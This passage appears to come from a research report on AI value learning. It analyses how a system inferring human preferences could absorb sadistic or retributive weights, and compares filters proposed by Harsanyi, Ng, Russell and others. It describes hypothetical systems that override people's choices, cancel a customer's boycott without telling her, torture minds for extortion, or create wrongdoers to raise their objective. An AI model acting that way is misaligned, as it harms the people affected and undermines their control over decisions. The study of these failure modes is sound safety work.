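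Adding people's rewards together requires a common scale, but a person's choices do not reveal the scale of her rewards, so they cannot show how much she should count in the sum. The formula sets the scale by giving each person's own welfare a weight of 1. This is another normative assumption, though it seems fair.

A system could also divide resources between people instead of adding up their utilities. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, consider an extreme version where it gives every living person a planet or a galaxy and makes no rules about what they do there. They think some people would almost certainly use theirs for widespread cruelty. Dividing resources would protect a man whom many neighbours faintly dislike, because none of them would spend much on hurting him. But it would leave a lone sadist free to do what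 he liked to anyone he could create or capture, whereas in a sum of utilities the preferences of a thousand mildly kind people would outweigh his.

### What a more capable system adds

Sotala and Gloor discuss *suffering risks*, or s-risks, which are risks of severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds running on computers. One possible cause they discuss is technology that makes cruelty easier. A future society could keep criminals alive indefinitely to torture them, or heal slaves so that their owners could injure them again. It could also run war games in which the computer-controlled characters were conscious. Players of today's games often kill thousands of computer-controlled characters, so the victims could greatly outnumber the players.

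These scenarios are speculative, and Sotala and Gloor accept that active sadism may be fairly rare today. But they point out that the Romans watched gladiators, some of them convicted criminals, fight for entertainment, and that many people still want criminals to suffer considerably. The scenarios make it easier to act on existing motives and don't require new ones.

A capable system could also find new targets. The learner will probably infer a preference for punishing a kind of person, such as cheats, because a preference for punishing one particular man would not help it predict anything else. People punish the cheats they happen to catch, but a system that could check every invoice and expenses claim in the city would find many more. If the learner had defined "cheat" loosely, the system would treat someone who rounded up his mileage like the man who stole the woman's £10.

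Such a system might even increase the sum it maximizes by creating wrongdoers. Suppose a person's welfare can range from −100 to 10, and that committing a theft changes the total weight on his welfare from 1 to −0.998. A happy, innocent man then adds 10 to the sum, and a thief in agony adds 99.8. Tempting the man to steal would therefore raise the sum, unless the theft did at least 89.8 units of harm. An ordinary retributivist wants thieves to suffer, but she would much rather nobody stole. A system that learned only from her reactions to past thefts could easily miss that preference.

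Human movements have widened their definition of an enemy. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes "purity spirals", in which members compete to show their commitment through ever more extreme measures, as happened during the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and China's Cultural Revolution. Some people presumably took part out of fear. A learner that updated its weights while observing them could wrongly infer growing hatred from their displays of commitment, which would give the system a stronger reason to punish.

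Finally, a system may lack the restraints that keep people from acting on these preferences. In the survey of students mentioned earlier, far more people had wanted revenge than had acted on it. Fear of arrest or retaliation would not deter a system that nobody could arrest or hurt. Empathy and a dislike of causing pain are harder to classify. If a man wants to hit his enemy but cannot bring himself to do it, his behaviour fits two inferences. The learner might infer that he values not hurting people, in which case the system would share his restraint. Or it might treat his reluctance as a bias that keeps him from getting what he wants, in which case the system would help him overcome it.

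### How cruelty gains influence

In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (2025), Buhler writes that sadistic preferences could affect the long-term future only if agents with such preferences existed and gained decisive influence. Whether such agents exist depends on how far ideas that encourage sadism spread, how people grow up, and whether developers train powerful AI systems in ways that produce sadistic preferences. Whether they gain decisive influence depends on whether they see a reason to seek power and a way to get it, and on how well others stop them.

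Even counting retributive preferences as sadism, as he does, he considers it very unlikely by default that any agent would create suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism. (He wrote the essay in 2024 and warns that it may no longer reflect his views.)

A cruel person normally has to win an election, stage a coup or rise through an organization before he can hurt many people, and others have a chance to stop him. A value-learning system that learned from everybody would act on his preferences even if he did nothing to gain power. If the system added up utilities, he would have only one share of influence among many, so the main danger would again come from preferences that many people hold.

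Buhler doubts that efforts to reduce sadism would always help. Research on the subject may draw attention to the ideas it is meant to counter. Sadistic agents may also tend to have traits that make them less likely to survive and spread, so less sadism could mean more agents and more conflict between them. He would also keep some spite, because an agent willing to frustrate others' wishes is harder to bully. The difference between spite and sadism would affect how a system tried to satisfy someone. A spiteful woman might be content if her enemy lost a promotion he badly wanted, even if he didn't suffer much, whereas a sadistic one would want to be sure he was in pain.

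### Values that are nearly right

An AI system whose objective was the welfare of minds, but which was slightly wrong about what was good for them, might do something worse than kill everyone. Sotala and Gloor argue that small changes to a plan for utopia could produce much more suffering than goals completely unlike ours. Most warnings about advanced AI concern systems whose objectives have nothing to do with human values. The standard example is a system that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, which might kill everyone, but its objective would not include making anyone suffer.

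Sotala and Gloor use Nick Bostrom's term "flawed realization" for a future shaped by a system that has got human values mostly right. In one of their examples, which involves no cruelty, some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause improper dreams, and they thought avoiding such dreams mattered more than avoiding the pain. A system that learned its values from these people could get much else right and still let a great many people suffer for the sake of propriety. Sotala and Gloor add that a flawed learner might pick up the human tendency to celebrate cruelty.

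An essay on the website Reducing Suffering illustrates the argument with two thought experiments. In one, a system has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses its sign, so the system fills the galaxies it can reach with whatever humans consider most evil. In the other, people ask for as many happy minds as possible, but the system slightly misunderstands happiness and creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. The second outcome would contain much less suffering per mind, because the suffering is only a by-product.

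The essay notes that error-correcting memory and independent checks could make a reversed sign less likely. But a learner that settled on Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair would make the same error, and checking the computer's memory would not reveal it. The sum of weights is even more fragile. In the example of the hated man, changing each person's weight by 0.001 moves the total from just above zero to −0.998.

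A learned preference for retribution differs from both thought experiments because the learner may have correctly inferred that many people want murderers to suffer. The result is a near miss only if what people want differs from what is good, or if they would not have wanted retribution on such a scale.

Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that a system containing everything it needs to identify what people value most also contains everything it needs to identify what they would consider worse than death. He therefore thinks that developers of early advanced systems should not aim for general inference of human values, which is the goal of ambitious value learning. Outcomes worse than death are a narrow target, since most simple objectives would merely kill us, so he believes developers can stay well away from them.

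This advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because any system capable enough to be dangerous would probably learn what people dread by reading what they have written. Yudkowsky's principle must therefore mainly concern what goes into the objective, though keeping something out of the objective is less reassuring than keeping it out of the system.

A system that is indifferent to minds can also have reasons to make them suffer, so the claim that only a system that cares about them would have one is too strong. Sotala and Gloor describe several such reasons. An indifferent system might build workers that feel pain because pain is an efficient way to control them, run detailed simulations of people to study them, or torture minds to extort something from a rival that cares about suffering. But it would cause suffering only when this served some other purpose, while a system with a negative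 weight on someone's welfare would look for ways to cause more.

The essay on Reducing Suffering doesn't claim that near misses are worse overall. A system with nearly correct values might know enough to avoid causing the worst forms of agony, while an indifferent one would have no reason to avoid it. The essay suggests that the risk from near misses is close to zero if nobody tries to give systems human values, rises as people begin to succeed, and returns to zero if they succeed completely. Nobody knows where the risk peaks or how close current research is to that point. Better value learning might therefore increase this risk for a while, even if it reduced the overall danger from AI.

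The argument relies heavily on multiplying small probabilities by enormous harms. The essay supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. If giving a system values that oppose suffering creates more than a one-in-a-million chance that it will maximize suffering instead, those values do more harm than good on average. The essay calls this calculation simplistic, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate either number.

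### What might limit the harm

Sotala and Gloor themselves give the most natural reply, that most people do not want others to suffer. For this reason, they expect research on giving AI systems human values to reduce the risk of vast suffering. In the town of 1,000, the hated man's total would become positive if only 84 people put a weight of +0.01 on him, even if the other 915 kept their weights of −0.002.

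But the 84 have to care about him in particular. General opposition to suffering is not enough if people make an exception for those they think deserve it. The learner also has to treat their mercy as a value rather than as squeamishness. And with exactly 84 sympathizers, the total weight on him is only 0.01, so the system would not torture him but would put very little effort into feeding him.

Two optimistic arguments that Sotala and Gloor discuss have similar gaps. Ben West argues that people are generally lazy rather than evil. In his view, they keep animals in factory farms because this is a cheap way to produce meat, and would stop if growing meat from cells were cheaper. This is plausible for harm that people cause through indifference, but an alternative without suffering would not satisfy someone who wants a murderer to suffer. Carl Shulman imagines civilizations that devote some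 of their resources to producing as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible. If both took about the same resources to produce, even a slight preference for kindness would leave more pleasure than suffering overall, but this would not help those who were made to suffer.

Another reply is that retribution has a limit. People who want a thief punished usually have a particular amount of punishment in mind, as the sentencing experiments suggest, and would object to more.

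The formula with a single weight has no limit beyond which a person wants no more punishment, so the learner would need a different formula. Suppose one woman gains 0.5 for every unit a cheat loses, however much he loses, while another gains 0.5 per unit up to 5 units and loses 0.5 for every unit beyond that. If neither can take more than 3 units from him, they will behave identically. If a system takes 100 units from him, the first woman gains 50 and the second loses 45. Experiments and everyday life rarely give people the chance to punish far more than they think is deserved, so there may be little evidence of where they would stop. Sentencing judgments made on paper are useful here because people can choose any sentence.

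Some people put no limit on how long punishment should last. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the researchers' criteria for inclusion. Between 11 and 14 per cent of those included in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever. The same people also separately chose "forever" as how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, between 19 and 25 per cent gave all three answers.

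The researchers urge caution, because the questions were abstract, many participants contradicted themselves, and people who answer online surveys for money often click through them quickly. Someone who agrees that hell should exist may also be far from willing to create it. Still, the survey gives some reason to think that a minority would set no limit on punishment for the worst offenders.

How much this minority matters depends on how the system combines people's views. Suppose 85 per cent of people want an offender to suffer for 5 years and 15 per cent want a million years. If each person's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the gap between the actual sentence and the one they want, total dissatisfaction is lowest at the median, 5 years. If it grows with the square of that gap, the total is lowest at the mean, about 150,000 years. Both formulas describe people who believe in proportionate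 punishment, and a learner would need to know how strongly people object to sentences that nobody has ever served.

The victim's own preferences are a further defence, which the formula already includes as the 1 at the start of the total. In the example of the hated man, his neighbours' preferences outweigh it. They would still do so however severe his suffering became, because their weights multiply his welfare, so anything that doubles his suffering also doubles their gain.

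His suffering would outweigh their satisfaction only if the satisfaction had a limit. If each neighbour gained nothing more once he had lost 5 units, the system would still take those 5, because the neighbours would gain a total of 9.99, but it would have no reason to take a sixth. A designer who wanted to prevent even that loss would have to remove ill will before adding up the utilities, or forbid such harm however many people want it.

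The learner can also count the victim's preferences only if it models the victim as having some. Sotala and Gloor worry about systems that take into account only humans, or only minds sufficiently like ours. A conscious character in a war game, or a mind that someone created in order to punish it, might never have been able to show anyone what it wanted. If the learner leaves such a victim out, the total doesn't include the victim's 1, and a single person with a weight of −0.002 is enough to make it negative.

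## Ways to keep harmful preferences out of the learned objective

In the town of 1,000 people, the system tormented one man because it added up everybody's feelings about him. The obvious remedy is to leave ill will out of the sum. Philosophers and economists proposed this decades ago, though they disagreed about how much to leave out.

### Leaving out malice, or all concern for others

In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), the economist John Harsanyi defines the social good in terms of people's preferences. He starts from a principle of preference autonomy, by which the final test of what is good for a person can only be her own wants. But he counts only her *true* preferences, the ones she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and was in a fit state to choose. Her *manifest* preferences, which her behaviour shows,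 may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion.

That rule already excludes some vengeful preferences, such as the wish to attack a man wrongly believed guilty. But Harsanyi accepts that someone could be calm and well informed and still want his neighbour to suffer. He adds a second rule, which excludes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" even when they are among a person's true preferences. He argues that our moral obligations to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and goodwill towards someone cannot oblige me to help him hurt another person out of malice. The rule excludes only the malicious person's hostile preferences. He remains a member of the moral community, and his other interests, such as relief from hunger or pain, still count.

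Harsanyi's theory needs this rule partly because of how he measures the strength of a desire. If someone risks his life to escape a government that bars him from university, Harsanyi takes this as a good sign that education matters greatly to him and deserves high priority. By the same measure, a man's desire to kill an enemy would also deserve high priority if he risked his life to do it.

Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion "laundering preferences" in a 1986 essay of that name. He distinguished input filters, which discard some preferences before they are counted, from output filters, which rule out some results regardless of the count. A ban on torture is an output filter. Goodin also argued that laundering can respect people's preferences, because people have preferences about what they prefer and may set aside in public decisions what they want in private. This argument is less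 convincing when people are proud of their grudges than when they are ashamed of them.

Yew-Kwang Ng, another economist, argued in 1999 that Harsanyi's reasoning leads further than Harsanyi took it. Ng would judge what is best for society by counting only each person's own happiness and ignoring people's concern for one another, whether kind or hostile. He argued that including this concern would count some people's happiness more than once. A son's happiness already counts because it is his. If his mother's wish for him to be happy counts as well, a child with a large family matters more than an orphan.

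Suppose 500 people in the town put a weight of +0.1 on a popular doctor, so that the total weight on her is 51. If the system ignores only negative weights, the total weight on the hated man rises from −0.998 to 1. Tormenting him no longer raises the objective in itself, but the system would still take 50 units of welfare from him to give the doctor one. Under Ng's rule, the doctor and the hated man both have a weight of 1.

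Ng's rule keeps part of a mother's love for her son, despite the usual objection that it discards love along with hate. The son's happiness still counts, and so does her delight when he does well, because that is part of her own happiness. The rule excludes wishes that never affect her feelings, such as her hopes for his life after her death. This is a loss if she wants something for him that would not make him happier, though it is not obvious that anyone else should then provide it.

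The objection is much stronger if the system does not count the happiness of some victims. If it counts only human happiness, animals matter only because people care about them, and Ng's rule would remove that concern. The rule is also unsuitable for a personal assistant that serves one person. If the assistant ignored a man's concern for his daughter, it would advise him to save his money when he asked it to buy her medicine.

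Ignoring only negative weights has a related fault. It removes the assistant's goal of hurting its owner's enemy but gives the assistant no reason to avoid hurting him while pursuing other goals.

### What Russell proposes

In one line of his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, under the heading "Nasty", Russell (2019) says to zero out "negative-altruism preferences" such as sadism, pride and envy. In this report's terms, this means raising every negative welfare weight to zero and treating people's feelings about their relative standing similarly.

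Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) also discusses changing people themselves. Russell thinks we will almost certainly want educational and social reforms that raise the "coefficient of altruism", the weight each person puts on other people's welfare, and lower the coefficients of sadism, pride and envy. He finds the idea of machines helping with this tempting, but warns that deliberately engineering preferences on a global scale is risky and calls for extreme caution. His caution seems right, and it is a reason to prefer the proposal in the slides, because zeroing out a weight changes what the system counts without trying to change how people feel about each other.

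In a forum discussion, *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a reader of the book could not see how a machine that learned from people's behaviour would end up benevolent, since people lie, steal and do much worse. One reply was that people usually lie and steal as a means to something else, and that Russell wants machines to learn the ends. That deals with instrumental harm but not with sadism. Another reply was that somebody would still have to specify which preferences were good, as parents do for children. The reader answered that if law and ethics constrain what the machine takes from behaviour, then behaviour is not the "ultimate source" of information that Russell's third principle says it is. This criticism is fair, because giving malicious preferences no weight is a moral decision by the designer, and the behaviour of malicious people provides no reason to make it.

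### Four cases and four filters

Four cases show what different filters would do. A torturer enjoys his victim's pain. A woman wants the man who robbed her to suffer. A judge sends a robber to prison for five years. Customers boycott a company until it stops dumping waste in a river. Most people would want a filter to discard the torturer's preference and keep the customers' preference, but they would disagree about the robbed woman and the judge.

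A designer can filter the data, limit the reward function, or choose a planning model in which cruelty counts as an error. The designer can also let the system learn all of people's preferences, then remove ill will before adding them together.

| Filter | Torturer's pleasure | Victim's wish for revenge | Judge's sentence | Boycott |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave harmful acts out of the data | Hidden, though other evidence may reveal it | Hidden, so she looks forgiving | Lost | Lost |
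| Allow no w below 0 | Stays, as part of his own welfare | Returns as a reward for punishing robbers | Stays, as a reward for applying the law | Stays, if the learner models deterrence |
| Treat cruelty as an error | Discarded, and the system may try to cure him | Discarded, and the system may restrain her | Discarded, unless the designer exempts courts | Discarded, unless the planner allows for deterrence |
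| Remove ill will before adding up | Discarded only if the filter also covers pleasure | Discarded, if the learner has identified it | Depends on whether the judge's motive counts as ill will | Stays |

### Choosing the data

Developers already choose what they train systems on, and Macé and colleagues suggest filtering out vengeful examples. But filtering does not remove the desire behind the vengeful acts, and a system trained without those examples may infer the wrong preferences from the remaining data.

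Deleting harmful choices from the data can lead a learner to infer that a vengeful person is probably kind. The player with w = −0.5 pays 1 token to take 3 from a cheat about 73 times in 100, so in ten encounters with cheats she punishes about seven times and refuses about three times. If the designers delete the seven punishments and keep the three refusals, a learner that starts with equal probabilities for weights of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, with β at 2, will assign a probability of 0.58 to +0.5 and only about 0.01 to −0.5. A system that relied on this estimate might give her the new address of a man she wants to punish.

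Deleting the refusals too would avoid that error, but the learner would then keep its initial assumptions about her. It could also still infer retributive preferences from the rest of the world. Russell counts artifacts and social structures as evidence of what people want. These include prisons, and it would be hard to hide all of them from the learner.

Filtering harmful behavior out of the training data seems better suited to a system that imitates people than to one that infers what they want. An imitator trained without examples of revenge is less likely to produce it. But filtering also removes evidence of who wants to hurt others, which a system needs if it has to keep people from hurting each other.

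### A limit on w, and how it leaks

A designer could instead give the learner all the data but restrict welfare weights to zero or above. The closest permitted weight for the vengeful player is then w = 0, which predicts that she would punish about 12 times in 100. She actually punishes 73 times in 100, so the learner has to account for the difference in some other way.

Noise can't explain why the player punishes more than half the time, since under the Boltzmann formula a player indifferent to the cheat's welfare never does. But suppose the learner can add a term to her reward function that is worth 1.5 tokens whenever a cheat is punished. Punishing costs her 1 token, so she gains 0.5 overall and punishes 73 times in 100, exactly as she would with w = −0.5. The new reward function obeys the limit on w because it gives no weight to the cheat's welfare, but it still contains a retributive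 preference because it values his punishment.

The learner needs little evidence to reach this conclusion. If it starts by giving the extra term a probability of 1 in 1,000, four punishments in a row raise this to 0.59 and five raise it to 0.90. A neural network that forms its own features could reach the same conclusion even if nobody had written such a term. If the formula is fixed and can't include one, the limit holds, but the learner then predicts her behaviour badly, and an engineer who wants better predictions may well add the term.

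The leaked version differs slightly from a negative weight. A fixed reward of 1.5 for each punishment gives a system a reason to punish as many cheats as possible, or to divide one fine into a hundred, but no reason to make the punishment severe. If the woman pays more to take more from a cheat, a fixed reward will not fit her choices. The learner will need a reward that grows with the cheat's loss, and a reward of 0.5 for each token he loses is the same as w = −0.5 for cheats.

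Other terms already in the formula, such as those for being behind and being ahead, can also express ill will. In the linear version of Stanley and colleagues' formula, someone who values her own payoff at 1 and the other person's at −0.3 makes exactly the same choices as someone who values her own at 0.7, gives no weight to the other's, loses 0.3 for each point she is behind and gains 0.3 for each point she is ahead. A limit on w alone rules out the first description but allows the second, so the system would still do the same things for her. The designer would also have to limit the terms for relative standing, as Russell's inclusion of pride and envy suggests.

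The torturer gets past the limit differently, because his pleasure is part of his own welfare and he can torture people even with w = 0. If one victim loses 1,000 units of welfare and each spectator gains 0.1 from watching, total utility rises once there are more than 10,000 spectators, even if nobody there puts a negative weight on anyone's welfare. Ng's rule would not prevent this either, if happiness is all that counts and the spectators really are happier.

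A designer could exclude any pleasure that depends on someone else's suffering. Chester's migraine experiment suggests that researchers can identify this kind of pleasure, at least in principle. But Harsanyi notes that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart disagreed with such exclusions. Smart imagined a universe containing a single sadist who is happy because he wrongly believes that others are in agony, and thought it better that he be happy than not. If Smart is right, the torturer's pleasure is bad only because it needs a victim, and a system could give him a convincing fake victim instead.

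Retributive preferences are hard to keep out of the learned objective because people also punish for other reasons. The judge may pity the robber and put positive weight on his welfare, yet sentence him because she thinks judges should apply the law. A reward for "the robber receives his legal sentence" correctly explains her decision. Banning every reward for punishment would stop the robbed woman's retribution from re-entering the objective under another description, but it would also force the learner to misdescribe the judge.

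Customers boycotting a company over river pollution might pay £2 more for another brand. A learner that models deterrence can explain this choice without assuming that they dislike the company. Otherwise, it may add a reward for the company's losses, and a system that acted on this reward would continue the boycott after the river was clean.

### Treating cruelty as a mistake

A planner that attributes every cruel act to a bias can keep cruelty out of the reward function. Some acts are clearly errors. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a game in which children point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and receive the treats on the tray they did not choose. Three-year-olds often point at the five even though they understand the rule. We can be confident that they do not want fewer treats, because children try to get more in almost every other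 setting. We have no similar evidence from the robbed woman's other behaviour that she wishes the robber well.

A designer who assumes that the vengeful player wants only her own money gives the system a reason to interfere. Under that assumption, her habit of punishing costs her an average of 0.73 tokens each time she meets a cheat, and a helper could save her that amount by taking the decision out of her hands. In discussing the general problem, Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her usual behaviour scores badly by that function. They add that there is no natural default, so a system that fails to make her rational is also overriding it. They conclude that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her.

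A system whose planner treats cruelty as an error might stop a torturer, and few people would object. But it could also count a judge's sentences as errors, or cancel a customer's boycott without telling her, supposedly for her own good.

As a safeguard, Sotala suggests evaluating the system's own actions by the person's values. If those values reject a future in which the system rewrites the person's brain, the system is not allowed to do it. A man who hates his own temper might agree to such help, while the judge would presumably refuse. The safeguard works only if the system gives weight to her refusal, and a planner that treats the sentences she hands down as errors could easily treat her defence of them as the same error.

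The system also can't expect cruel people to choose a cure. Russell observes that someone who prefers A to B has no obvious reason to undergo an experience that she knows will make her prefer B. He is more comfortable with processes that don't push people in a predictable direction, such as travel or joining a community that explores many moral traditions. He accepts that some people would deny that these are neutral. Such experiences might make the robbed woman more forgiving, or they might convince her that she was right.

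### Removing ill will before adding up

The remaining filter lets the learner infer hostile preferences accurately but keeps them out of the objective. The system makes a second version of each person's utility, sets every negative weight on another person to zero, and adds up these versions instead of the originals. The total weight on each person is then 1 plus any positive weights from others, so it is never below 1. Negative weights therefore can't give the system a reason to make anyone miserable for its own sake.

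The system can still use the filtered-out preferences to predict behavior. For example, it can predict that the robbed woman may attack the robber, and keep them apart. However, the filter removes only what the learner has identified as ill will. If the learner has represented her desire as a reward for punishing robbers, the filter will miss it unless it also checks such rewards.

The filter also has to separate the hostile part of a preference from the merciful part. Suppose a woman wants a cheater to lose 5 units but would object if he lost more. Her objection protects him, and a filter that discarded her whole preference because it concerned punishment would remove that protection.

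An output filter is a useful addition because it doesn't depend on anyone's motive. A rule that the system must never torture anybody applies whether the spectators' enjoyment appears as a negative weight, a reward for punishment or part of their own welfare. But a rule against all harm would also forbid prisons and boycotts, so the designer has to limit the rule to more severe harms, and the system could still inflict harms just short of that threshold. Filtering the inputs is still worthwhile when the rule would block the worst results, because a persecuted minority may reasonably object to a system that weighs up how much its persecutors would enjoy hurting it, even if the system always decides against the persecutors.

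### Finding out what the motive was

Most of these filters require the learner to distinguish malice from deterrence, duty and other motives. It cannot do this from behaviour alone, so the designer has to supply a normative assumption.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, reading the program that estimates Alice's chances would show whether she wanted money or wanted to flatter Bob. This assumes that what a person wants is the aim that makes sense of her calculation.

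One program might estimate how much the robber will suffer and pay to punish him if the estimate is high enough. Another might estimate how many robberies the payment will prevent. Both could pay in the same cases, but only the first would have suffering as its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if Alice were human, we could in practice tell the difference by watching what she did when she knew Bob's hand, though our interpretation would rely on many normative assumptions. Similarly, we could watch what a punisher did when she knew that a punishment would prevent nothing.

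An assumption of this kind helps to identify a person's motive, but not to decide whether a system should serve it. If someone looked inside the torturer and found a process that maximized pain, they could use the assumption to conclude that he wants others to feel pain. They would need a further assumption, like Harsanyi's, to discard that preference.

A learner could also use people's values as evidence of their other values. De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for his distinction between what an outcome o is worth in itself, r(o), and what it is worth as a means:

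V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Impact(o, x) is the difference that outcome o makes to the expected value of another outcome x. Suppose a customer boycotts a company to stop its dumping. She values an end to the dumping at 50 more than its continuation, and thinks that lost sales would raise the chance of its ending from 20 to 30 per cent. She places no value on the company's loss in itself, but the loss is worth 5 to her through its impact (10 per cent of 50). A filter that removed any positive intrinsic reward r for other people's losses would therefore not affect her boycott.

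The leak can reappear here. The robbed woman may value the outcome "justice is done" at 5 and believe that this is certain if the robber suffers and impossible otherwise. The robber's suffering then has an r of zero and an impact of 5, just like the company's loss. But the dumping could stop without any loss to the company, whereas justice as she understands it requires the robber to suffer. A designer could ask whether the further outcome is possible without the harm, and treat the preference as retributive if it is not. It may turn out to be possible even when a victim says she wants justice, since a confession might satisfy her.

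A learner could also use a person's other values to infer how much punishment she would accept. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten other things the cousin presumably values. In the same way, a learner might infer that a woman who wants a robber in prison would be horrified by a thousand-year sentence, given how she feels about her own brother's conviction. But it could also infer that she wants kinds of wrongdoers she has never thought about to suffer, so the method can extend a cruel preference as readily as limit it.

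People's accounts of their motives are also evidence. Suppose 30 in 100 spiteful people admit to spite when asked, while 2 in 100 other people falsely admit to it, either as a joke or because they are too hard on themselves. An admission would multiply the odds of spite by 15, but a denial would multiply them by only about 0.7. These numbers are invented, but denials are likely to be weak evidence whenever people have a reason to hide their malice. People may also be mistaken about why they punish, as the experiments by Crockett and Carlsmith suggested.

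People are probably better at judging whether they stand by a desire. Sotala mentions the drug addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it, a conflict that an ordinary utility function handles badly. Someone who wants revenge might likewise say he wishes he could let the matter go, and a learner could treat that as a reason not to help him get it. This approach is sensible for people who disown their cruelty, but it doesn't protect against a torturer who is content with himself.

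Relying on enjoyment would be worse. Sotala tentatively gives more weight to what people like than to what they merely want, to set aside compulsions. By that standard, the torturer's pleasure looks like a real value, while a judge who hates passing sentence might seem not to value it unless the learner also counted her feelings about justice. Sotala's framework does treat moral intuitions as a source of value. This would help the learner infer that the judge values passing sentence, but it could also lead the learner to count hurting people as a value for anyone who felt righteous about it.

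### Whether retribution belongs on the list

Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve punishment and that punishing them is good, or at least right. Immanuel Kant thought that if the people of an island agreed to disband and leave, they should first execute the last murderer in prison, even though nobody would be left there to deter. Retributivists will object that a filter against retributive preferences removes part of morality by misclassifying it as malice.

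Harsanyi's argument for excluding antisocial preferences doesn't fully settle whether to exclude retributive ones. He says that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another out of sheer ill will. But a retributivist is not asking for a favour, and she need not bear the offender any ill will and may even be sorry to see him punished. Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences does include resentment, which victims of crime typically feel, but many retributivists regard resentment as a proper response to being wronged.

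However, a retributivist also has good reason to want retributive preferences kept out of the sum. She wants the offender to get what he deserves, which does not depend on how many people dislike him or how strongly. The hated man in the town might be innocent. She would object at least as strongly as Harsanyi to a system that punished him because 999 people each wanted it slightly. She could accept a filter that excluded such preferences, provided that people could still decide through laws and courts how to punish offenders.

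Removing retribution altogether could make some punishments harsher. Suppose a bicycle thief gains £100 and the police catch one thief in 50. If deterrence were the only aim, the fine would have to be more than £5,000 to make theft unprofitable on average. People who think punishment should match what the offender deserves would probably find that outrageous, but a careless filter would discard the sort of preference behind their objection.

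Someone also has to decide which preferences are antisocial. Harsanyi acknowledges that he has no general test. He mentions that the philosopher Leonard Nelson proposed respecting only people's legitimate interests but never gave a clear criterion for them, and says that a satisfactory theory would be a major step forward. Without one, a designer has to work from a list, and even a short list is contentious. Harsanyi and Russell both include envy, but many of the players who burned money in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment seem to have been protesting against undeserved gifts. A learner that classed this as envy would discard a view about fairness. In 1956, an Alabama grand jury indicted leaders of the Montgomery bus boycott under a law against conspiring to hinder a business, and a designer who shared the grand jury's view would have listed the preference for boycotting as antisocial.

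Sen and Williams suggest that rights could help keep harmful preferences out. In their example, Mr A does not want to read a book, but he wants even more for Ms B not to read it. Each person's reading is their own affair, so his stronger desire may deserve less weight. This way, nobody has to decide whether he is malicious, prudish or worried about her. Rights help less with the robber, because people disagree about which rights he lost by committing the robbery.

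A fixed list of excluded preferences will also become outdated. Russell points out that the Romans enjoyed gladiatorial slaughter and that later generations may find our treatment of animals repulsive. He wants machines to follow the current preferences of living people, not those of designers who may be long dead. An instruction to give no weight to sadism, pride and envy would itself be a designers' preference, even if it is a good one. Letting people revise the list by vote would keep it up to date, but a majority that hated a minority could vote to remove that hatred from it.

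Finally, a filter that removes too much could leave a system unable to defend anyone. Macé and colleagues warn that making AI systems less spiteful might make systems that share human values easier to exploit, though they do not think this makes the effort harmful overall. In the boycott example, if the company knows that a system acting for its customers will never accept a loss to make the company worse off, the company can keep dumping waste in the river.
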